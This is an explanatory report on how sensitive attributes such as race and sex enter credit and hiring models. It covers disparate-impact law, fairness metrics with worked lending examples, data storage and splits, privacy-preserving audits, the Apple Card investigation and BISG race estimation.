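# Protected Attributes in Fairness Pipelines: Auditing, Training and the Law on Credit and Hiring

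## What a sensitive attribute is and where it can enter a model's development

A sensitive attribute is a personal trait, such as race, sex or age, that someone uses to compare a statistical model's outcomes across groups of people. This report covers the models that lenders and employers use to sort applicants. An analyst fits a formula to the records of past borrowers or hires, the formula turns a new applicant's details into a score, and the firm uses the score to approve, reject or shortlist the applicant. The firm may have the attribute because the applicant stated it, or may have estimated it from other information, such as a surname and an address.

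An attribute is "protected" when a discrimination law covers it. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) distinguish a protected ground, which is a legal category, from a sensitive attribute, which is the entry in a data file that represents it and may be missing or estimated. They distinguish both from special category data, which European data protection law protects most strictly and which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A German bank that records its applicants' sex therefore holds data on a protected ground, but not special category data. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fairlearn's guide to its open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, "sensitive" means only that the designer should pay attention to the trait. Including the trait in a prediction is sometimes better than leaving it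 out, though the law may not allow a lender or an employer to do so.

Without data on applicants' sex, nobody can work out whether a model approves women as often as men. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed write in *Awareness in Practice* (2019), "Organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." When Congress asked for a study of credit scores and discrimination, the Federal Reserve had to join the Social Security Administration's demographic records to a national sample of credit files, which nobody had done before. It published the results in 2007. Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and the other toolkits that appear in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study of practitioners, all require demographic data too.

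Legislators and regulators have wanted to stop firms from disadvantaging people by race or sex, and also to stop them from holding the information that would let them do so deliberately. These aims are hard to reconcile. US credit regulators feared from the outset that collecting race data to detect discrimination would make discrimination easier. The result, according to Bogen and colleagues, is that mortgage lenders must collect such data, other consumer lenders largely may not, and large employers routinely do. According to *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), some companies avoid demographic data even where they are allowed to use it, because discovering discrimination without a plan to fix it could expose them to liability.

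### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and the attribute matters differently to each. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A lender commits it by giving men five extra points, or by deliberately favouring them through another variable. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) give literacy tests for voters as an example of using another variable in this way. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, an employment decision is unlawful if race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part.

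Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. It does not require a discriminatory motive. The nearest European terms are direct discrimination for disparate treatment and indirect discrimination for disparate impact.

Computer scientists have borrowed this legal vocabulary, which causes some confusion. They often call a model free of "disparate treatment" if group membership is not among its inputs, and free of "disparate impact" if it selects every group at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues call these technical properties treatment parity and impact parity instead, because a model can have both and still violate the law.

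A disparate impact case proceeds in three steps. The official summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives them for employment, and Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, for lending:

1. Disparity. The person who brings the claim shows that a particular practice causes worse outcomes for a protected group.
2. Business justification. The firm defends the practice. An employer must show that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity"; a lender might show that its model separates borrowers by predicted creditworthiness.
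3. Less discriminatory alternative. The claimant can still win by pointing to another practice or model that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity. Under Title VII the claimant must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it.

So unequal outcomes can raise the question of liability, but they don't establish it on their own. A lender can document its business justification without knowing anyone's race, but it needs that information to calculate the disparity and to tell whether an alternative model would reduce it.

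In 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, which set federal policy against the disparate impact test, and federal agencies carried out that policy in 2026. In a rule effective July 21, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, took the position that the credit statute does not authorise disparate impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In June the Department of Justice rejected the federal disparate impact guidelines for employers in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. Workers can still bring their own suits under Title VII, as Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

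### Measuring a disparity

Take a lender that receives 10,000 applications for personal loans, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. Its model approves 4,800 applicants in A and 840 in B. Write G for an applicant's group and Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and read the vertical bar as "among those with". The selection rate of a group g is then

selection rate(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = approved applicants in g ÷ all applicants in g

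which gives 60% for A and 42% for B. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio(g) = selection rate(g) ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For group B that is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) uses the same definition for the bias audits the city requires of automated hiring tools. If a tool produces a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", which comes from US employment regulation and which people often misapply elsewhere, according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*.

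A ratio conceals the level of the rates. Approval rates of 6% and 4.2% would also give 0.70, though the gap between them would be 1.8 percentage points and not 18. Selection rates also take no account of who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could equalise them by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that if repayment differs between the groups, equal rates would rule out even a perfect prediction of who repays. They propose comparing the true positive rates, meaning the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. With Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay if approved, the difference is

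difference in true positive rates = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

and Hardt and colleagues call a model with a difference of zero one that satisfies equal opportunity.

Whether the model approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups is a better question for a lender, but it is much harder to answer. Suppose that 6,000 applicants in A would repay and the model approves 4,500 of them, a true positive rate of 75%. Suppose also that 780 of the 840 approved applicants in B repay. Repayment rates then look similar, at about 94% in A and 93% in B. But the true positive rate in B also depends on how many of the 1,160 rejected applicants would have repaid. If 420 would have, B contained 1,200 creditworthy applicants and the model approved 65% of them, ten points fewer than in A. If only 260 would have, the model approved 780 of 1,040, or 75%, the same rate as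 in A. The impact ratio is 0.70 and the repayment records are identical in both cases. Rejected applicants never take out the loan, so the lender can only estimate which case applies.

### What the lender sees without group data

Without the column that records each applicant's group, the lender still knows that it approved 5,640 of 10,000 applicants, or 56.4%. It knows how many borrowers defaulted, how well the score predicted default, and how approvals vary by postcode. It can also confirm that the model takes no group label as an input. But it cannot divide the 5,640 approvals into the two groups' totals of 4,800 and 840.

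Knowing the size of the groups would hardly help. If the lender knew that exactly 2,000 of its applicants belonged to B, the total number of approvals would still be consistent with approval rates of 0% in B and 70.5% in A, or 100% in B and 45.5% in A. Names and addresses narrow the range. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses them to estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each race or ethnicity. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that, without strong assumptions, such estimates generally leave a range of possible disparities rather than a single figure.

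Leaving the attribute out of the data does not make a model neutral, because other variables can stand in for it. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the attribute. It may be a single item, such as a postcode or the first name on a résumé, or a combination of items, such as the browsing history described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports an audit in which a model could reconstruct gender from the variables that remained after gender was removed. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, measures a proxy's strength by how far its most revealing value shifts the odds of group membership. If one in five of a lender's applicants belongs to group B, the odds are 1 to 4. In a postcode where four in five applicants belong to B, the odds are 4 to 1,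 so the postcode has multiplied them by 16. Deleting every proxy is seldom attractive, because some also help to predict default. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses postcode as an example of this problem. Measuring a proxy's strength also requires group labels, recorded or estimated, so a lender without them cannot tell which of its variables are strong proxies.

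### Seven points of entry and three kinds of use

If the lender obtains the attribute, the attribute can enter the model's development at seven points. The table lists them in rough chronological order.

| Point | What the firm does with the attribute | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Asks applicants for it or estimates it | None yet |
| Storage | Keeps it with the other data or in a separate file | None yet |
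| Data split | Checks that each group appears both in the records for fitting and in those for testing | Preparation for an audit, though it can affect which records shape the model |
| Fitting | Lets it influence the formula | Training-time, or scoring-time if the formula keeps it as an input |
| Choice between models | Compares candidate models by their group outcomes and picks one | Outside all three definitions |
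| Scoring | Lets it affect an applicant's score or the cut-off | Scoring-time |
| Audit | Compares the model's outcomes by group | Audit-only |

Audit-only use means that the firm measures outcomes by group and never uses the attribute to fit, choose or run the model. The lender who computes the 0.70 and files it away has gone no further than this. Its model can remain attribute-blind, that is, the analyst fits it and the firm runs it without the attribute as an input. (The research literature calls this approach "fairness through unawareness".)

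In training-time use, the attribute influences how the model is fitted but is not an input when the firm scores a person. For instance, an analyst might add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups' approval rates, so that the fitting procedure favours formulas with a smaller gap. In Lipton and colleagues' formal description, ordinary fitting takes the features X and outcomes Y of past applicants and returns a rule that maps X to a decision. Training-time use also takes the attribute Z, but the rule it returns still maps X alone to a decision. Sharma's remedy for proxies is another example of training-time use. The analyst uses group labels to learn a correction to a revealing variable such as postcode, and the lender then applies the correction to new applicants without knowing their group.

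Scoring-time use puts the attribute, or an estimate of it, into the decision about a particular person, so the rule maps X and Z together to a decision. The method of Hardt and colleagues does this by leaving the existing score unchanged and setting cut-offs by group. If the lender required 620 points in group A and 600 in group B, an applicant with 610 would get the loan only if she belonged to B.

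Engineers more often sort methods into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, according to whether they change the data, the fitting or the finished model's predictions. This classification is useful for writing software, but it does not sort methods by the legal concern, which is whether a person's own group membership affects how the firm treats that person. Training-time and scoring-time use differ on this point.

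Using the attribute to choose between models fits none of the three definitions. Suppose the lender fits two attribute-blind models that predict default equally well, and adopts the second because its impact ratio is 0.78, while the first model's is 0.70. Neither formula contains the attribute, and the attribute did not influence how either model was fitted. But the use is not audit-only either, because the lender compared approval rates by group to decide which model to run. As a result, some applicants in B now get loans, and some in A may lose them.

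## Storing the attribute and dividing the data

A lender that has obtained its applicants' group labels must decide where to keep them. It could add a column to the table it uses for modelling, but then every analyst who opens the table sees each applicant's group, and a careless one may fit the model on it. A safer design keeps the labels apart and joins them to the lender's decisions only for an audit. For the lender with 10,000 applications it would work like this:

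1. Separate table. The application form asks about group on a page of its own, and the answers go into an attribute table. The modelling table holds income, debts, postcode and, later, the lender's decision.
2. Pseudonymous key. In the attribute table a random code replaces the applicant's name and application number. A custodian outside the modelling and audit teams holds a third file, which matches codes to application numbers.
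3. Named people. Modellers and loan officers can open only the modelling table. Two named auditors can open the attribute table.
4. Join. For an audit, the custodian swaps the application numbers on the list of decisions for codes. The auditors match the codes, count approvals by group and release only the totals: 4,800 of 8,000 in A and 840 of 2,000 in B.
5. Log. The system records who opened the attribute table, when, for which model and for what purpose.
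6. Retention and deletion. The lender sets a date on which it deletes the matching file, the attribute table and every copy. US record-keeping duties may fix the earliest date.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act sets similar safeguards for firms that use special category data to detect bias.

The codes should be random. If the lender computed them from application numbers with a public formula, anyone with a list of those numbers could run the formula and look for matches. Even random codes do not make the data anonymous, and totals can also reveal a person's group. Suppose the auditors report 840 approvals among 2,000 applicants in group B on Monday, and 841 among 2,001 on Tuesday. Anyone who knows that only one application arrived in between can tell that the applicant belongs to group B.

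The log is the lender's evidence that it used the attribute only for audits, but it records who opened the table, not who heard the audit results. If an auditor tells the modellers that the impact ratio is 0.70 and they refit the model until the ratio rises, the attribute has influenced the model even though the modellers never saw the attribute labels.

Deleting labels also has a drawback, since the lender can't then recheck an old audit or run a new model on the same applicants. The networking site LinkedIn still chose not to keep a table of its members' estimated race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, explain that LinkedIn rejected an earlier design with encrypted storage, partly because the company would still have been holding sensitive data. It now computes the estimates for each measurement and deletes them afterwards.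 This works for estimates, but a lender that asks applicants for their group has to keep the answers somewhere.

### How the toolkits handle it

Fairlearn takes the attribute as a separate vector or matrix, `sensitive_features`, alongside the features X and the outcomes y. For an audit, the analyst passes the outcomes, predictions and attribute to a metric function, and the model never receives the attribute. The methods in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* need it at different stages. The "reduction" methods refit a model under a limit on the gap between groups, so they need the attribute for fitting but not for prediction. `ThresholdOptimizer`, which implements the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues, needs it for prediction too. An auditor can therefore often tell training-time from scoring-time use by checking whether the code passes the attribute to the prediction step.

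Passing the attribute separately does not remove it from the features, so an analyst who wants an attribute-blind model also has to delete the column. The example code in MLJAR's *fairness binary classification*, a guide to an automated modelling tool, copies the sex column from the feature table and then splits the table with the column still in it.

IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, originally put features, outcomes and protected attributes into one table. In one of its own examples, the user asks to keep only age and years of education, but the resulting features also include sex, because AIF360 always keeps the protected attribute. The newer interface moves the attribute into the table's row labels. This keeps each label attached to the right applicant, but many standard processing steps return an array without row labels, and AIF360 warns that later steps will then fail.

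A separate vector must have the same rows as the features, in the same order. If someone sorts the features but forgets the vector, each group label is matched to an arbitrary applicant. The approval rates of both groups then move towards the overall 56.4%, and the audit finds almost no disparity, which is worse than stopping with an error message. Matching on the pseudonymous key avoids this mistake.

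### What group labels do in each part of the data

An analyst usually divides the records into three parts, so as not to judge a model on the same people who shaped it. With a 60/20/20 division, the lender's applicants fall out as follows:

| Part | Group A | Group B | Purpose | What group labels can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,800 | 1,200 | Fit the formula | Weight or constrain the fitting; an attribute-blind model needs none |
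| Validation | 1,600 | 400 | Choose settings and decide when to stop | Steer those choices |
| Test | 1,600 | 400 | Measure the finished model | Supply the audit |

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) keeps to these roles. It sets aside 20% of the data for testing and divides the rest into fitting and validation sets. The analyst tries a range of strengths for a fairness penalty, picks one based on its group results on the validation set, refits the model on the full 80% and evaluates it once on the test set. The analyst also checks accuracy, because a model that predicts the same value for everyone would satisfy the fairness measures but be useless.

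A firm can most easily use the attribute without noticing when it works with the validation set. Suppose the lender's model consists of decision trees, and the fitting code never reads a group label. The analyst tries tree depths from three to six, compares approval rates by group on the validation set, and chooses three because it gives the smallest gap. Or the analyst fits the model in repeated passes over the data and stops after the pass with the smallest gap. In both cases, different group labels could have produced a different formula, so the use is no longer audit-only.

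Programs that search for good settings need one number to optimise, and Fairlearn's *Assessment* describes a function that turns any group comparison into such a number. A line or two of code can therefore make the metric that an auditor computes on a finished model the target of the search. A long search also measures the gap many times on the same people, which is a source of error. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) avoids this by creating extra datasets for tuning.

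Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. They compared seven training methods on four public collections of images and text. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Each group was a combination of an attribute and a correct answer, such as blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. With group labels available for validation, the best method that also used them in training averaged 80.5%, and the best that did not averaged 76.2%. When they chose settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method.

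Later work attributes much of that loss to using average accuracy as the substitute. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and compared rules for when to stop training on six of the datasets. On average, stopping when overall accuracy peaked left accuracy on the worst group 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping when worst-class accuracy peaked left it only 1.8 points below. The classes are the labels the model predicts, such as blond or not blond, so the second rule needs no group labels either. A lender could apply it by measuring accuracy separately for repayers and defaulters, and stopping where the lower of the two accuracies is highest.

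The rule probably works so well because the smallest groups in these datasets often belong to the rarer class, as blond men do. This may not be true in lending. A model can be equally accurate for repayers and defaulters overall and still reject creditworthy applicants in group B more often than those in group A.

Researchers still use group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used them to choose the final version of every method it compared, including those that train without them. *ProME* (2026) also assumes group membership is known during validation. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports better results for the worst group when the validation data include group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation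 Shift* (2026), which studies tabular data like a lender's, tunes several methods on estimated groups when true labels are missing.

With little data, however, tuning on the worst group can backfire. In simulations from *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026), tuning on the worst group's loss helped that group when there were 26,000 training points but became unreliable with 260. With the smaller dataset, one method served its worst group less well than when tuned on everyone's loss, because an estimate from a few people is mostly noise. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a similar problem with many groups, and got better results for the worst group by tuning on the average of the three worst. All of these experiments concern accuracy, not approval rates, so they are indirect evidence for a lender. Still, they suggest that group labels in validation are most useful when the groups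 are large, and that a sensible rule without labels recovers much of the benefit.

### Stratified splits and small groups

If the lender draws its 20% test set at random, it will get about 400 members of B, give or take 16, a variation that hardly matters. But a group with only 100 applicants would have about 20 in the test set, give or take 4, and an unlucky draw could easily leave it with 13. A stratified split avoids this by drawing 20% from each group separately. Analysts often stratify by outcome alone, as the MLJAR example does, which keeps the proportions of repayers and defaulters the same in each part but leaves the proportions of the groups to chance. Stratifying by group and outcome together keeps both sets of proportions the same. Whoever makes the split needs the group labels, so in the separated design the auditors would make it and hand the modellers a list of application numbers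 for each part.

Stratification fixes the size of each group in the test set but cannot make a small group large. The standard error of the gap between two approval rates, roughly how far the measured gap typically lies from the true one, is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

where p is a group's approval rate and n its number of members in the test set. For the lender this gives

√[ 0.60 × 0.40/1,600 + 0.42 × 0.58/400 ] ≈ 0.028

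The measured gap is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12.6 to 23.4. The impact ratio is 0.70, with a corresponding interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.79, so the lender can conclude, but only narrowly, that the ratio is below 0.80. Four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from B, so a larger sample of A would barely reduce it.

A gap in true positive rates is even less certain, because it is estimated only from creditworthy applicants. If the test set includes 1,200 people from A and 240 from B who would repay, and the model approves 75% and 65% of them respectively, the gap is ten percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. This assumes the lender knows which rejected applicants would have repaid.

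If a group has 20 members in the test set and the same approval rate as B, the standard error of its rate alone is √(0.42 × 0.58/20), or about 0.11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%. Auditors quickly reach groups this small when they combine attributes, for instance to look at women over 60 in group B.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that changes with the size of the group. The auditor counts approvals and rejections inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the usual formula. Otherwise, the auditor simulates many pairs of approval rates consistent with the counts, and reports a disparity only if the central 95% of the simulated gaps excludes zero. The researchers also calculate the smallest group in which any result could establish a disparity. If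 a model rejects 40% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least eight rejections to establish one. If it rejects 90%, as a screening tool for a popular job might, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. For groups below the minimum size, an audit will find "no significant disparity" however the model treats them.

The lender can pool several years of applications or, once the model is running, count approvals among all applicants, since approval rates don't require a test set of known outcomes. It can also merge groups. For one test of a ranking system, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members because the test needed enough neighbouring pairs from different groups. Merging may hide a disparity that affects only one of the merged groups.

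### Hiding individual attributes from the modeller

In the separated design, somebody at the lender can still look up an applicant's group. One alternative is to give the labels to an outside body. Veale and Binns proposed such a trusted third party in 2017, and *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) lists its drawbacks: people must reveal their attributes to yet another organisation, someone may hack it, and the modeller must show it the model. A simple audit of approval rates avoids the last drawback, because the third party needs only the decisions. According to Osoba and colleagues, Airbnb uses an external facilitator and third-party demographic estimates to compare booking acceptances, and Meta uses external facilitators to measure how it delivers advertisements.

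Kilbertus and colleagues propose encrypted computation instead, so that no organisation sees the attribute. Each person's device encodes it as a number z and picks a random number r. The device sends z − r to the modeller and r to a regulator, using arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64, so that either share alone looks like a random number. The modeller and the regulator then run a protocol that computes on the shares without revealing z. The protocol can check and certify a finished model, or train a model under a limit on the gap in selection rates. It can also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the certified model, which lets an applicant check that the modeller used that model for the decision.

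On a laptop, with five public datasets, certification took less than a second. Training took from one minute for 512 records to 111 minutes for 65,536, several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training. The protocol also has to round numbers and approximate some functions, although accuracy stayed within 4% of a conventional method. The protection fails if the modeller and the regulator combine their shares. *Blind Justice* describes a prototype, and its training procedure is still training-time use of the attribute even though the modeller never sees it, so encryption addresses the privacy concern but not the discrimination question.

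LinkedIn runs a related system in production, for measurement only. Its responsible-AI team holds the race estimates, which come from BISG and from a voluntary survey that covers about 6% of US members. A product team holds the results of the system under test. Both teams encrypt their data, and each adds its own encryption to the other's member numbers. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so a member has the same encrypted number in both files, and the responsible-AI team can match the rows without identifying the members. It then deletes the numbers, decrypts the race estimates, and uses them to weight the product team's results, which stay encrypted. The product team can decrypt only the group averages. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier account of the system, describes the aim that neither team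 should ever learn a member's identity, race probabilities and test data together.

Osoba and colleagues report two production measurements and found no statistically significant disparity in either. To estimate the margin of error, the system repeats the encrypted calculation on about 1,000 resamples of the data. It leaves out members outside the United States, because BISG uses US census data, and residents of some states, because of local privacy laws. In one measurement, every group scored below 80% of the system's overall average, which the researchers attribute mainly to these exclusions. LinkedIn also requires legal approval, sets minimum group sizes and prohibits certain measurements, which helps prevent anyone from singling out a member by comparing successive reports.

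Survey answers get a further layer of protection, called local differential privacy. Before using an answer, the system sometimes replaces it with a random different one, so that nobody can be sure what a given member said. A parameter ε sets how often. With k possible answers, the true one survives with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5 and six categories, so each answer has a 90/95 chance of being recorded unchanged, and 5.26% of answers change. A higher ε means less protection, and Osoba and colleagues place 4.5 at the high end of what researchers consider a strong guarantee on its own. At that value, a recorded answer can be up to 90 times as likely under one true answer as under another. Within a single measurement, LinkedIn relies mainly on the encryption and the separation of the two teams to protect members' answers.

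The random changes also distort the measurement, especially for a small group. If the lender with 10,000 applicants switched 5.26% of its labels between A and B, about 421 members of A would be recorded as B, alongside 1,895 true members of B. The recorded approval rate in B would rise from 42% to about 45%, the measured gap would shrink from 18 points to 14.5, and the measured impact ratio would be 0.76. The lender knows how often it switched labels and can correct for this on average, but the corrected figure has a wider margin of error.

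## Auditing outcomes by group, with recorded or inferred attributes

The lender with 10,000 applications already has a headline result, an impact ratio of 0.70. Before anyone else can rely on that figure, an auditor has to work through five steps:

1. Fix the model and the population. The auditor records the model's version, its cut-off and the dates of the applications, and decides who counts as an applicant. Dropping people who withdrew halfway can change the ratio. People whom the lender's website discouraged from applying never enter the data, and no later step brings them back.
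2. Join the attribute to the decisions. The auditor matches the two files on the pseudonymous key and counts the applicants whose group is still unknown.
3. Compute the metrics with intervals. With all 10,000 applicants, the gap of 18 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 15.6 to 20.4, and the impact ratio one of about 0.66 to 0.74. The auditor should choose the metrics and groups in advance, because anyone who tries enough of them will find a large gap by chance.
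4. Test explanations. The auditor checks whether the gap persists among applicants who are alike in income, debts or other characteristics that bear on repayment.
5. Report. Readers need the counts behind each ratio, the source of the group labels and the number of labels missing.

### Testing explanations

Suppose the auditor splits the lender's applicants into two income bands:

| Income band | Applicants in A | Approved | Applicants in B | Approved |
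|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5,600 | 4,200 (75%) | 680 | 510 (75%) |
| Lower | 2,400 | 600 (25%) | 1,320 | 330 (25%) |
| All | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 2,000 | 840 (42%) |

The model approves both groups at the same rate within each band. The 18-point gap arises because 70% of applicants in A fall in the higher band, compared with 34% in B.

Such a table does not show that income predicts repayment well enough to justify its weight in the model, or that no other model would serve the lender as well with a smaller gap. If the auditor instead compared applicants within postcodes, and the applicants in nearly every postcode came almost entirely from one group, the gap could vanish only because postcode is a proxy for group. If a gap remains within income bands, the bands may be too wide, or the model may rely on some other input that differs between the groups.

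An audit of an attribute-blind model can establish that outcomes differ, by how much, and among which applicants, but not that group membership caused a particular rejection. Changing an applicant's recorded group and running the model again does not help, because the model does not use that attribute and its output will stay the same however large the disparity is. Changing the applicant's income shows how the score depends on income, but not why incomes differ between the groups.

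Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a way to locate disparities more precisely. Their auditor repeatedly compares the model's decisions on one person from each group, then averages the differences among people with similar values of a given feature. On a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they estimated larger racial disparities among people with several earlier arrests. They warn against interpreting such a result as the feature's causal effect on the model.

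Intent is even harder to establish, since approval counts look the same whether an analyst chose postcode to predict default or to exclude group B. Auditors need documents and interviews to tell which.

### The Apple Card investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services used both kinds of evidence in its investigation of the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued. PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims* quotes a customer's 2019 complaint that the card's algorithm had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns. The department then opened an inquiry and reported in March 2021.

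The regulator's investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses from the two companies, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed underwriting data on about 400,000 New York applicants, according to Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination*. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that they examined the card's policies for signs that the bank intentionally judged applicants by sex, and checked the underwriting data for unequal outcomes.

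Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that the regulator found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Superintendent Linda Lacewell, quoted by Banking Dive, offered a partial explanation for the complaints: someone who is only an authorised user on a spouse's accounts may wrongly believe that the two of them have the same credit profile.

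This finding resembles the equal approval rates within income bands. It is good evidence that the bank did not apply a harsher standard to women with the same credit records as men, but it does not show whether those records put women at a disadvantage. According to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), the regulator's report acknowledged that the data creditors use to build and test models "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes", even when no one has broken the law.

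### Where the attribute comes from

The most direct way to learn applicants' group membership is to ask them, but some decline, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. Kallus and colleagues mention that US health insurers lack race data on most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it. Suppose 500 of the lender's 2,000 applicants in group B leave the question blank, and the model approved 150 of them. Among the 1,500 who answered, it approved 690, or 46%. If the applicants in A who left the question blank were approved at the same rate as the rest of A, the measured impact ratio would be 0.46 ÷ 0.60, or 0.77. The true ratio is 0.70, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

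A second source is another organisation's records, as in the Federal Reserve's study of credit scores. Linking requires an identifier that appears in both files, such as a Social Security number, and an agency willing to share. Many datasets lack such an identifier. The public records of US mortgage applications, for example, include applicants' stated race but not their names, so an outside researcher cannot attach those labels to another lender's customers. Linking also loses people whose records don't match, and an auditor should check whether they come disproportionately from one group.

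A lender with neither source can estimate race with BISG, which combines two US census tables. One gives the racial composition of people with each common surname, and the other gives the number of people of each race who live in each small area. (Whether a lender may lawfully run such an analysis is a separate question.)

### Working out a BISG probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with a particular surname, living on a particular block, belongs to group B:

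P(B | surname, block) = P(B | surname) × P(block | B, surname) ÷ P(block | surname)

The census does not publish where the members of each group with each surname live, so the middle term is unavailable. BISG therefore assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are independent. Someone in B named Jones is then as likely to live on the block as anyone else in B, and P(block | B, surname) becomes P(block | B). With two groups, this yields the formula in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026):

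P(B | surname, block) = P(B | surname) P(block | B) ÷ [P(B | surname) P(block | B) + P(A | surname) P(block | A)]

Take a surname whose bearers belong to B with probability 0.30 and to A with probability 0.70. The applicant's block holds 0.0004 of all adults in B and 0.0001 of all adults in A. Then

P(B | surname, block) = 0.30 × 0.0004 ÷ (0.30 × 0.0004 + 0.70 × 0.0001) = 0.00012 ÷ 0.00019 ≈ 0.63

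If B makes up a fifth of all adults, a probability of 0.30 for B is already above average, and the block multiplies the odds of B by four. The result is therefore higher than a surname that points to A might suggest.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose people in B with this surname mostly belong to families who settled elsewhere, so they are half as likely as other members of B to live on the block. The correct calculation then uses 0.0002 instead of 0.0004, and the probability falls to 0.46.

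When a surname is missing from the census table, BISG can use only the address, and in this example it would return 0.50, B's share of the block. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the surname files omit many minority surnames because few people have them, and that the census often undercounts minority groups. As a result, BISG makes more mistakes for some races than for others.

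### How accurate BISG and its successors are

Researchers test these methods on voter files from states such as Florida, where voters state their race when they register. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method for fair-lending work, reports that BISG is right for about 85% of Florida voters when the auditor assigns each person to the most likely category. But BISG misses 99% of the people in the category "Other", so an audit that relies on it reveals almost nothing about them. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* notes that some researchers also consider BISG's six categories too broad to reveal groups with distinct disadvantages.

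The best-known extension, BIFSG, adds the first name. If the applicant's first name is twice as common in B as in A, the odds of B double and its probability rises from 0.63 to 0.77. BIFSG makes a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and address are all independent within each group.

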